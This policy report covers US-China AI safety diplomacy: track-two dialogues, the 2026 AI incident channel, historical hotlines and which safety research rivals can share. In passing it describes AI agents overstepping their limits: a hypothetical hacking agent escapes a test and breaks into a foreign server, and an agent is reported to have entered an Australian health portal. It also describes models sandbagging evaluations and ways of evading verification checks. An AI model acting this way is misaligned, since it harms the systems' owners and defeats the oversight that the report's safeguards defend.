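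Americans have mixed motives too. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, told an Asia Society audience in July 2026 that dialogue lets the United States see where Chinese AI is going. According to Chow, she added that without dialogue Washington would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade a sceptic in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a good reason to keep its engineers out of the dialogues.

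Hass and Edelman reply that the talks rest on "mutual interest", not on trust or shared goals. This works for subjects such as bioterrorism, since both countries lose if a terrorist group obtains a biological weapon, whatever each thinks of the other's export controls. It works less well for the control of AI systems inside a company or an army, where each side may suspect the other of asking questions to learn its secrets.

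Critics also worry that talks will replace action. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommends a narrow dialogue alongside as much pressure as possible through export controls. Kimmel, who favours talks, agrees that either government might want them only to appear responsible or to delay binding rules.

Unofficial dialogues are less open to this charge than official ones, because governments don't have to suspend sanctions for professors to meet in Venice. The risk grows as these dialogues feed into government talks. Xiao suggests that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before an official dialogue. A diplomat would call this ordinary courtesy, but American critics already complain that Washington has to make concessions merely to get China to the table. They have a point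 if the meeting only produces an agreement to meet again. The objection hardly applies, though, to a glossary or a list of risky model behaviours, which require neither government to concede anything.

### Tension, travel and the law

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has outlasted the pandemic and two changes of American president. China suspended official talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, but the AI dialogue continued in later years. The dates of most rounds aren't public, so it is hard to tell whether a crisis delayed any of them. Hass describes progress as "jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing.

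The National Committee's 2025 round also went ahead, although Washington had raised tariffs and Beijing had restricted rare earth exports that year. Its delegates said track two talks were often the only working venue for serious discussion of these subjects.

The low profile of these meetings probably protects them. A government can suspend official talks to show anger publicly, but cancelling a private seminar in a neutral country would not serve that purpose, because few people know about it. The International Dialogues are less protected because they publish names and photographs, but a Chinese government that wants to appear responsible on AI has reason to welcome them.

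Travel is a more immediate problem. The National Committee's delegates asked the United States to make it easier for Chinese experts in AI and semiconductors to get conference visas and to avoid "unjustified visa denials". By September 2026, Xiao was writing that researchers from the two countries had increasingly limited chances to meet. She says they need to be able to attend meetings without worrying that doing so will make later travel harder or cause political and regulatory trouble for their employers. She recommends meeting online or in third countries. Meeting in a third country avoids the need for an American visa, but it doesn't help if a scientist's own government or employer refuses permission to leave.

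The Brookings dialogue could also lose its funding. It has relied on two private foundations, and either could change its priorities without a vote or a public explanation. Private funding protects the series from American budget cuts, but the SAFE Research Act, if Congress revived it, could threaten the federal grants of American scientists who work with certain Chinese institutions. It isn't clear whether signing a joint statement would count as such work.

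Sanctions would damage these dialogues more than any of the obstacles above. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in 2026, some people in Washington accused Chinese companies of copying abilities from American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. If the Treasury put a company on its Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, an American organiser could not pay for the company's scientists' flights or hotel rooms without permission, and even giving them safety advice at an online meeting might count as a banned service.

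## US-China government talks and the AI incident channel

In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments promised to use a warning line for AI incidents. Experts at a private meeting can suggest such a line, but only the governments can commit to using it. By early December, neither government had publicly explained who would send a warning, who would receive it or how serious an accident would have to be to warrant one.

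### One meeting in Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent technical experts and officials from the National Security Council and the State Department, while China sent mostly diplomats, led by the head of the foreign ministry's department for North America. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and complained about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, which the American team had not come to negotiate. The governments published separate summaries and set no date for another meeting.

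In Lima that November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make, since the United States had adopted the policy in 2022 and China had shown no sign of planning anything else. Neither government proposed a way to verify it, but both published the commitment in nearly the same words, which they have rarely done on AI since.

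A month later they renewed their science and technology agreement, which dates from Deng Xiaoping's visit to Washington in January 1979. It provides a framework for joint work between government agencies. In the 1990s, for example, American and Chinese health researchers followed about 250,000 Chinese women and showed that folic acid pills prevent serious birth defects. The agreement had lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions, and some members of Congress opposed renewing it because they thought China had gained more from it.

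The version of the agreement signed on 13 December 2024 runs for five years and is narrower. It covers only basic research between government agencies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, which the US government considers to include AI. It also adds rules on researchers' safety and equal data sharing. Universities and companies lost little because they never needed the agreement to work together. But it would have been a natural legal basis for a joint government project on testing AI models, and the governments preserved the agreement partly by excluding such projects.

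### Two accounts of one agreement

The United States and China held no official AI talks for two years after the Geneva talks. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume them but signed nothing on AI, as Stan (2026) notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

US and Chinese officials finally met on 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. The Americans kept chip export controls off the agenda, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen them for discussion. China's account of the meeting listed AI among the topics but did not mention the proposal.

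Trump expected little from Xi's visit to the White House later that week. He said superintelligence would be a big topic, but "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Late on 25 September, however, the White House announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China confirmed them the next day. There appears to be no joint text, so the two announcements have to be compared.

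| | White House | Chinese government and state media |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Work areas | None in September; Bessent named two in November | None |

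The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence" throughout. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American choice of words, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Four days after the announcement, Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in American usage, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

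This is mostly branding, but it could cause trouble. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more able than any human, so an official who took the American name literally could decide that a fairly ordinary agent breaking into a server was not an "SI incident". A Chinese official would have no doubt that it was AI-related.

The American work areas came from a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing models and wanted them to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, presents the exchange on testing as an American hope. That seems the safest reading, because Beijing had not publicly agreed to the exchange.

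Washington has also set limits. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). An incident channel can continue despite such statements because it commits neither country to regulate anything. Joint model testing would be much harder to reconcile with them.

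### The round due in November

There appears to be no public report that a separate round of the dialogue took place in November. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met two days later in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records Xi's call for closer coordination against AI's safety risks but mentions neither a dialogue round nor the channel. Bessent did not mention either in the CNBC interview covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

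The governments may count the presidents' conversation as the November exchange, since Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Officials may also have met privately. No participant list, agenda or result is public, and neither government has announced that the channel is working.

The summit produced a broad statement about military AI. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first version would require a human to approve every target a drone selects, while the second might require one only for the decision to launch an attack. In China's account, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control and did not mention the military. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*,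 found nine days after the summit that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Trump also told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that he and Xi had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons was much narrower, but both governments had published it.

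Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Xi still met Trump and raised AI safety. This is mildly encouraging, because Beijing has suspended official talks over other disputes. But China may only have wanted to protect its trade truce with the United States. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

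### How a warning would travel

A useful warning depends on five steps, and the governments have publicly defined very little of any of them.

| Step | What has to happen | What the governments have said |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices that an AI system has done something dangerous | Nothing |
| Threshold | Officials decide that it is serious enough to report | Only that it must be "serious"; the US proposal spoke of national security |
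| Sender | An office with authority to speak for the country sends the warning | A government sends it, but no office is named |
| Recipient | Someone on duty receives it and knows whom to tell | The other government receives it, but no office is named |
| Response | The recipient acknowledges it, checks the facts and decides what to do | Nothing |

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear what type of incident would be reported and what a notice would contain. In a November speech, Bessent added one detail, that a government would report incidents involving its own models.

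Suppose an American laboratory is testing an agent that looks for security flaws. A mistake in the test gives the agent access to the internet, and it breaks into a server at a Chinese provincial health department.

1. Detection: Chinese engineers see an intrusion from rented computers in the United States. The laboratory may not notice until somebody reads the agent's logs, but it is the only party that can know nobody ordered the attack.
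2. Threshold: the agent has read some staff schedules and harmed nobody. Officials in Washington might not call that a national security event. Officials in Beijing can't yet tell whether the agent is also inside a power company.
3. Sender: the laboratory has to find the right American office, and that office has to get permission to tell a rival about an American company's failure.
4. Recipient: a Chinese official has to pass the warning quickly to the engineers who are watching the server, and to anyone who is considering retaliation.
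5. Response: the warning should give the time of entry, the addresses the agent used and confirmation that the laboratory has shut it down. Chinese engineers can compare this with their own records and see whether the intrusion stops.

Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the break-in was an accident. An American spy agency could hack the server, get caught and then blame a runaway agent. The laboratory could make its explanation more believable by handing over the agent's full logs, but these might reveal how good the agent is at hacking and which flaws it can exploit. A government that receives a warning therefore has to decide how far to trust it, which is easier if earlier, less important warnings were accurate.

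The delay in the first two steps may be the biggest problem. After OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, the company took months to tell the Australian government, even though Australia is a US ally. A Chinese ministry that found a similar intrusion would have settled on its own explanation long before the company told anyone in China. A government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received, so the channel would work much better if both countries required their laboratories to report such incidents to their own government within hours.

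The country that suffers the intrusion may also be the first to discover it. Its most useful message would then be to ask whether the model involved was the other country's. Bessent's description covers warnings about a government's own models, and it isn't clear whether the channel would also carry such questions. It also isn't clear who would be responsible for a model whose weights anyone can download. If a criminal in a third country used a Chinese model on rented American computers, each government could reasonably say that it had no duty to report the incident.

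Choosing a threshold also involves a trade-off. If each country reported every strange intrusion, the other might receive 200 warnings a year, only two of which mattered, and its staff would soon stop reading them carefully. A very high threshold would produce few false alarms, but the warning might arrive only after the damage was obvious. Christopher LaRoche thinks the lack of shared criteria could lead one country to mistake a technical accident for an attack, according to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

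### The Moscow hotline

An AI incident channel is usually compared to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a message between the leaders could take half a day to send, decode and translate. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line, which opened that August. It used teleprinters because written messages were easier to translate accurately and less likely to contain careless remarks. Operators at both ends tested the line every hour.

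The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and American carriers launched aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were only going to investigate. Soviet forces could see the aircraft but not tell why they had been launched, much as Chinese engineers could see an intrusion without knowing whether anyone had ordered it.

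The hotline also worked without a set threshold, because the two leaders could decide for themselves what was worth a message. This suited a few great crises better than it would suit AI accidents, which may be frequent, technical and hard to recognise. In 1971 the superpowers agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. Officials could apply this threshold without consulting a president. The AI channel has no public equivalent, and one would be difficult to write because a dangerous action by an AI agent is much harder to recognise than a detonation.

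### Incidents at sea

The US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, signed in May 1972, is a closer model for frequent accidents. The two countries' warships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. Under the agreement, captains had to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions, and not aim guns or missiles at each other's ships in mock attacks. The navies reported incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them.

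Naval officers ran the system, so they could treat a near miss as a professional matter. Even a captain who disliked Soviet foreign policy wanted to avoid a collision. The yearly meetings gave each navy a reason to keep honest records, because its officers would have to discuss incidents face to face. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop. In 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea.

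An AI agreement on this model would include rules of conduct as well as a hotline. The governments could, for instance, require laboratories to keep tests of hacking agents off the open internet, and their engineers could review the year's accidents together. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make a related point in their title, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

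The comparison has limits. A warship flies a flag and its captain answers to a government, but an AI agent may leave no sign of who sent it, and private companies run most of the advanced ones. Both navies were also large enough to do each other serious harm, which gave them similar reasons for restraint. American and Chinese AI agents may be close enough in ability for the same to apply, but neither government can count the other's agents as it could count ships.

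### Calls that China did not take

The more worrying precedents come from US-China relations. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. American officials spent hours calling Chinese counterparts who did not answer. Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline to Beijing had rung for hours in empty rooms.

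The military talks that China suspended over Taiwan in 2022 were still on hold in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister the same day, and Beijing refused. Its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere. Regular military contacts resumed only after Biden and Xi met that November.

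There are two common explanations for unanswered calls on US-China crisis lines, and they suggest different remedies. One is that Chinese officers can't speak to foreigners in a crisis until senior leaders have agreed on a position, which may take many hours. The other is that Beijing deliberately refuses to talk. Some Chinese officials compare crisis lines to a seat belt that encourages a reckless driver to speed up, because they think American ships and planes would stay further from China's coast if an accident were more frightening.

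The 2001 case fits the first explanation fairly well and the 2023 case fits the second. If delay is the problem, the governments could agree in advance that a duty officer may acknowledge a warning and pass on technical facts without discussing blame. That wouldn't help if Beijing had decided not to talk. But China has less reason to withhold contact over a runaway AI agent than over a surveillance flight, since it has AI laboratories of its own and may one day need to convince Washington that an incident at one of them was an accident.

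The United States has also suspended talks in a crisis, halting nuclear talks with Russia within days of the invasion of Ukraine. In September 2026 the United States and China also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If they fail to make ordinary military calls reliable, the AI channel will be harder to trust.

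### Authority and expertise

Many specialists argue that neither government has a single body with both the technical skill to judge an AI incident and the authority to act on it. In Washington, the Treasury has led the talks with China, the White House science office has described the limits of those talks, and the Commerce Department houses the government's main AI testing centre. In Beijing, the foreign ministry announced the dialogue, the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services, and other ministries handle industry and state security.

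The US delegation at Geneva in 2024 included experts, but the two delegations could settle very little. Bessent, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang led the New York talks. They had plenty of authority, but none is an AI specialist. Lower-level teams continued the discussions the next day and may have included technical staff, but there is no public list of participants.

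China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This arrangement helps because trade officials meet often, both presidents care about the results, and a round on AI doesn't need its own summit. But it also exposes the AI talks to quarrels over tariffs and rare earths. If the trade truce broke down, the officials responsible for AI safety would also be punishing each other's exporters.

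The lack of a single body is a bigger problem for judging a warning than for sending one. The operators of the Moscow hotline didn't need to understand missiles, because they only had to pass messages to people who did. An AI warning might consist of server addresses and a few lines of an agent's log, and somebody would have to decide within hours whether they showed an accident or an attack. A small office could do this if it had engineers on call and could reach senior officials at night.

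The United States and the Soviet Union created something similar for nuclear weapons. Under a 1987 agreement, each opened a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, staffed around the clock, to exchange the notices that arms control treaties required. Most of the notices were routine, such as the date of a missile test. The line between the centers still worked in November 2024, almost three years into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, when Russia used it to tell the United States that it was about to launch a new type of ballistic missile. The warning came about half an hour before the missile hit the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

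Washington and Beijing could copy this without creating a new ministry. Each would name an existing office, give it a short list of incidents to report, and have it exchange a daily test message with the other. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested to EconoTimes that cooperation might start with non-sensitive technical information. Test messages would reveal even less than that, and they would show within a day if either government had stopped answering.

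## Which AI safety research rivals can share

A government can learn through an incident channel that a rival's AI system has gone wrong, but preventing such accidents takes research, and some of that research is much riskier to do with a rival. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical AI safety by how much a country could lose by cooperating on each, and judged that research on verification and on shared protocols suits rivals best.

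Cooperation can mean either coordination or collaboration. Countries coordinate when they state common goals and pursue them separately, as the signatories of the Seoul statement did in 2024. They collaborate when they work together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did in testing OpenAI's o1 model. Rivals can often coordinate on subjects where collaboration would be unacceptable to them.

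### Four risks

- Advancing the frontier: joint safety research may make the world's most capable AI systems more capable still, including in harmful ways.
- Helping the rival catch up: the rival may gain more than its partner does, either from the results or from the knowledge and resources that the partner supplies.
- Exposing secrets: the work may reveal sensitive information about other strategic technology.
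- Creating openings for harm: a partner could misuse shared computers or plant a backdoor, which is a hidden way into a system.

The two capability risks don't always occur together. Suppose a joint project finds a way to train models with 10% less computation. If neither country knew the method, both gain and the gap between them stays about the same, but dangerous models arrive sooner everywhere. If American laboratories were already using it, only Chinese laboratories gain. An official who wants to preserve the American lead will worry more about the second outcome, while someone who fears loss of control has good reason to worry about both.

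### How a safety method made models more useful

Both of these risks come from capability spillover, and reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. A language model that has had only its basic training continues text, so it may answer a question with three more questions. The method changes this behavior in three steps.

1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one.
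2. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer.
3. The developer adjusts the original model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

Safety researchers wanted a way to teach AI systems human preferences that are hard to write down as rules. But a model that does what people want is also a better product. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with such a method to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Later that year, the company used the method to build ChatGPT.

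The small model made better use of its knowledge than GPT-3 but didn't have more of it. This improvement still counts as spillover because Bucknall and colleagues include any safety advance that makes a system more suitable for deployment. Research that only measures something about a model carries less of this risk. For instance, a meter that records how much computation a training run used doesn't change the model.

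### How the four areas compare

Bucknall and colleagues rated each area on each risk.

| Area | Advancing the frontier | Helping the rival catch up | Exposing secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
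| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Research on verification mechanisms develops ways to check claims about AI, including whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset, how much computation it used, and whether an auditor reported the results truthfully. Rivals can limit each check to a claim they have already agreed to reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Rivals also benefit from doing this research together, because a government is more likely to trust a checking device that its own engineers helped design.

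Protocols are written procedures and agreed practices, such as companies' plans for managing severe risks, a common definition of an AI incident, and standards for guarding model weights. Bucknall and colleagues also count reviews of the science, such as the *International AI Safety Report*. They rate cooperation on protocols lowest on every risk because protocols mostly record what everyone involved already knows. For the same reason, both sides may learn little from them. Countries can also use the process to favour their own companies, as they sometimes do in standards committees.

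A protocol can be useful abroad without any meetings. In November 2026 two Chinese organisations, the developer Z.ai and the safety group Concordia AI, published guidance on managing the risks of models with downloadable weights (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). A developer in Paris or California can use it without contacting either organisation.

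Infrastructure means the shared software and machines that researchers need. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, offers Inspect, a software package for testing models. A more ambitious proposal is an international computing cluster for safety experiments, with countries sharing the costs as they do at CERN. But a cluster that can run large safety experiments can also train dangerous models, and a partner could tamper with it. Bucknall and colleagues say that sharing a machine at least gives partners a better chance of noticing what the others are doing.

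Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Methods testers use to draw out a model's full ability can also improve it in ordinary use. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress. Tests for bias or false statements cause much less concern.

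The reason to prefer verification and protocols is therefore that they require rivals to share less new or secret knowledge. But the table only modestly supports a strict ranking. No rating is higher than "moderate", and verification and evaluations get the same rating for openings for harm. The ratings are also preliminary judgements by researchers who all worked at Western institutions. A Chinese group might have rated verification as riskier, since American inspectors could learn a lot from visiting a Chinese data centre.

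The comparison also leaves out the benefits of working together. Brookings' *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks* proposes that the two countries exchange testing protocols and red-teaming methods, and Castro (2025), in *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI*, also favours red-team testing. These proposals fall largely under evaluations, but they are compatible with the ratings because a riskier project can still be worthwhile if it prevents more harm, and Bucknall and colleagues don't advise rivals to avoid evaluations altogether.

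### A test for dangerous biological knowledge

Suppose an American and a Chinese institute want to know whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon. The American one could be the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. China has no clear counterpart, as Asia Society notes, but the Shanghai AI Lab is one candidate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports the laboratory's own risk tests and calls for standard benchmarks for dangerous abilities that nobody had yet assessed.

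The institutes could proceed as follows. All the numbers are invented.

1. They agree on the rules: 200 questions, the broad subjects, the tools a model may use, the number of tries and how to mark the answers. They set the alarm level at the average score of a group of biologists.
2. Each institute writes its own 200 questions and keeps them secret.
3. Each publishes a hash of its questions, a short code that a computer calculates from the file. Changing one word changes the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the questions. An auditor can later confirm that the institute didn't swap in easier ones.
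4. Both institutes test the same four older models, whose weights anyone can download. They score 20, 32, 44 and 56% on the American questions and 28, 40, 52 and 64% on the Chinese ones. The Chinese questions are therefore about 8 points easier.
5. Each institute tests its own country's newest model. The American model scores 61% on the American questions, and the Chinese model scores 66% on the Chinese ones.
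6. Subtracting 8 points puts the Chinese model at 58% on the American scale. The two models are therefore about equally knowledgeable, since a score near 60% on 200 questions is uncertain by about seven points either way.

If the biologists averaged 50% on the American questions, both models are probably above the alarm level. The governments learn this without either institute seeing any of the other's questions.

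| Material | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects, number of tries and marking rules | Publish | They contain no dangerous knowledge, and other countries can use them |
| Scores of the older models | Exchange privately, or publish without names | A public ranking would show criminals which model to download |
| Questions, correct answers and models' replies | Withhold | They could teach the subject, and a model trained on them would pass without showing its real ability |
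| Methods for drawing out the ability | Withhold | Anyone could use them on another model |
| Results for the newest models | Publish only whether each is over the alarm level | An exact score would reveal how advanced the model is and give others a target |

Partial publication has a precedent in China. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. It rated two high-risk and nine medium-risk but has anonymised most of its results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

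An institute could still lie about its score. Dong points out in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. For very large models, such proofs still take a great deal of computation. Another option, which needs less computation, is a sealed computer: the American institute loads its encrypted model, the Chinese institute loads its encrypted questions, and the machine releases only the score. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that such systems can keep test data private. But both institutes would have to trust whoever made the computer's chips, and most of the best AI chips are American designs.

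Proof that a test took place doesn't show that the test was good. A model may score low only because it recognised the test and held back. An institute that is better at drawing out hidden abilities will make its own country's models look more dangerous. Rival institutes can correct for part of this difference by testing the same older models, though the newest models may need newer methods.

The example uses three of the four areas. The agreed rules are a protocol, the hash and the sealed computer are verification mechanisms, and the questions belong to evaluations. Most of the danger is in the questions, which the institutes never share. Officials who have to approve a project may find it more useful to ask which parts would be shared than which research area it belongs to.

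### Secret hardware

Verification looks harmless partly because Bucknall and colleagues rate only the research on it, which can begin with public equipment. Using the results can reveal sensitive information. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre also sees its security systems, and a device that reports on a chip's activity may require detailed knowledge of the chip. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge both problems and point to proposals for devices that would work with any chip the data centre uses, which would avoid some of the exposure.

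The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, even on pessimistic assumptions, countries could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, though verifying some would require large investments in equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends that the parties choose a narrow set of claims for outsiders to check and keep weights, training data and test questions hidden. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists methods that don't need access to chips, such as audit trails that are hard to falsify and legal protection for whistleblowers.

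The politics of sharing research on AI chip verification may be harder than the engineering. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe checks on where a chip is, who is using it and for what, which could be ready in about a year. They suggest that the same checks could help monitor future international agreements, but the immediate purpose is to enforce American export controls. A Chinese engineer invited to improve a location check would reasonably suspect that it would be used to keep chips out of China.

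### Teaching a rival to cheat

Someone who helps to design a check also learns how to get around it. This matters more when the check has to be secret to work. A well-designed cryptographic proof is secure even if the other side knows everything about the method except the key, so rivals can develop it together. But a surprise inspection or an undercover operation fails if the target knows what to expect.

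Many useful checks are somewhere in between. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to enforce a ban on certain kinds of AI research, including whistleblower rewards, interviews and an AI system that reads a laboratory's code. A government with its own copy of that system could rewrite forbidden code until the system stopped flagging it. Publishing a verification tool's code so that outsiders can look for backdoors, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest, also makes it easier to practise evading the tool.

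Some cheating would be hard to catch no matter how well the partners guarded their methods. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. That many chips fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no way to find every such cluster in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a cheater would eventually need more chips, and larger projects are easier to detect.

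This objection weakens the case for sharing every verification method, but not for sharing some. The safest to share are those that both sides could publish in full and still trust.

### Ratings from 2025 and the models of late 2026

Developers now train AI agents by setting them tasks and rewarding success. A good test of an agent contains a task, a realistic computer system and automatic marking, which is almost exactly what this training needs. Bucknall and colleagues thought general software for running tests carried few risks, and that still seems right for a package such as Inspect when it contains no tasks. But a shared library of hacking tasks could also be used to train agents to hack, so the risk ratings for infrastructure and evaluations now look too low for hacking.

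Automating AI research also changes what verification has to detect. Interviewing a scientist reveals little if the scientist's AI agents did the forbidden work. Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, but that monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections.

Other changes have made sharing safer, because a leader gives away less when its partner already knows more. Jewish World Review reports a count by Concordia AI in which China's monthly output of papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The number of papers is weak evidence of their quality, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an observation that the Shanghai AI Lab's risk tests share methods with American and British ones. The low ratings for protocols have therefore held up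 best, since the two countries now share more knowledge that protocols can record.

### What researchers have produced together

Most AI safety papers by American researchers have no foreign co-authors. The clearest example of a joint paper from 2025 is *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025). Six of its 13 authors worked at Chinese organisations, including Tsinghua and Fudan universities and the Shanghai AI Lab. The others came from Western groups such as Redwood Research and Mila, a Canadian institute.

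The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They started from the red line that scientists had agreed on in Beijing, that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval. They asked what developers would have to do to make that approval meaningful, and recommended four safeguards.

1. Developers should understand in detail how they train and test their systems, even when AI agents do most of the work.
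2. They should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.
3. They should quickly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that AI-accelerated research creates.
4. They should protect their most important software from theft, including theft by their own AI systems.

Developers should have the first two safeguards in place by the time AI agents automate most of their research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues say a laboratory has reached that point when losing its agents would reduce its productivity more than losing half of its engineers and researchers. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so some of them may have passed it. The safeguards are not binding, but the third would help governments get the prompt reports that an incident channel needs.

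In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into claims that each can check. Its 12 Western and Chinese authors include Jeffrey Ding, who studied the sharing of nuclear safety devices. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, mathematical proof and infrastructure. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing, with help from governments and industry.

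The World Internet Conference published a broader report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the same month. People from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Cambridge led the report, and contributors came from companies such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud and from several European universities. China's internet regulator organises the conference, so the report is more likely to reach Chinese officials than most joint work, but Western governments may trust it less. The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus was broader still, with 88 signatories from 11 countries, according to China Focus.

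A few people account for much of this cooperation. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum and Sören Mindermann of Mila helped write the Bucknall study and the papers on automated research and on verification. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge worked on both November publications. The work would suffer badly if a few researchers lost their funding or visas.

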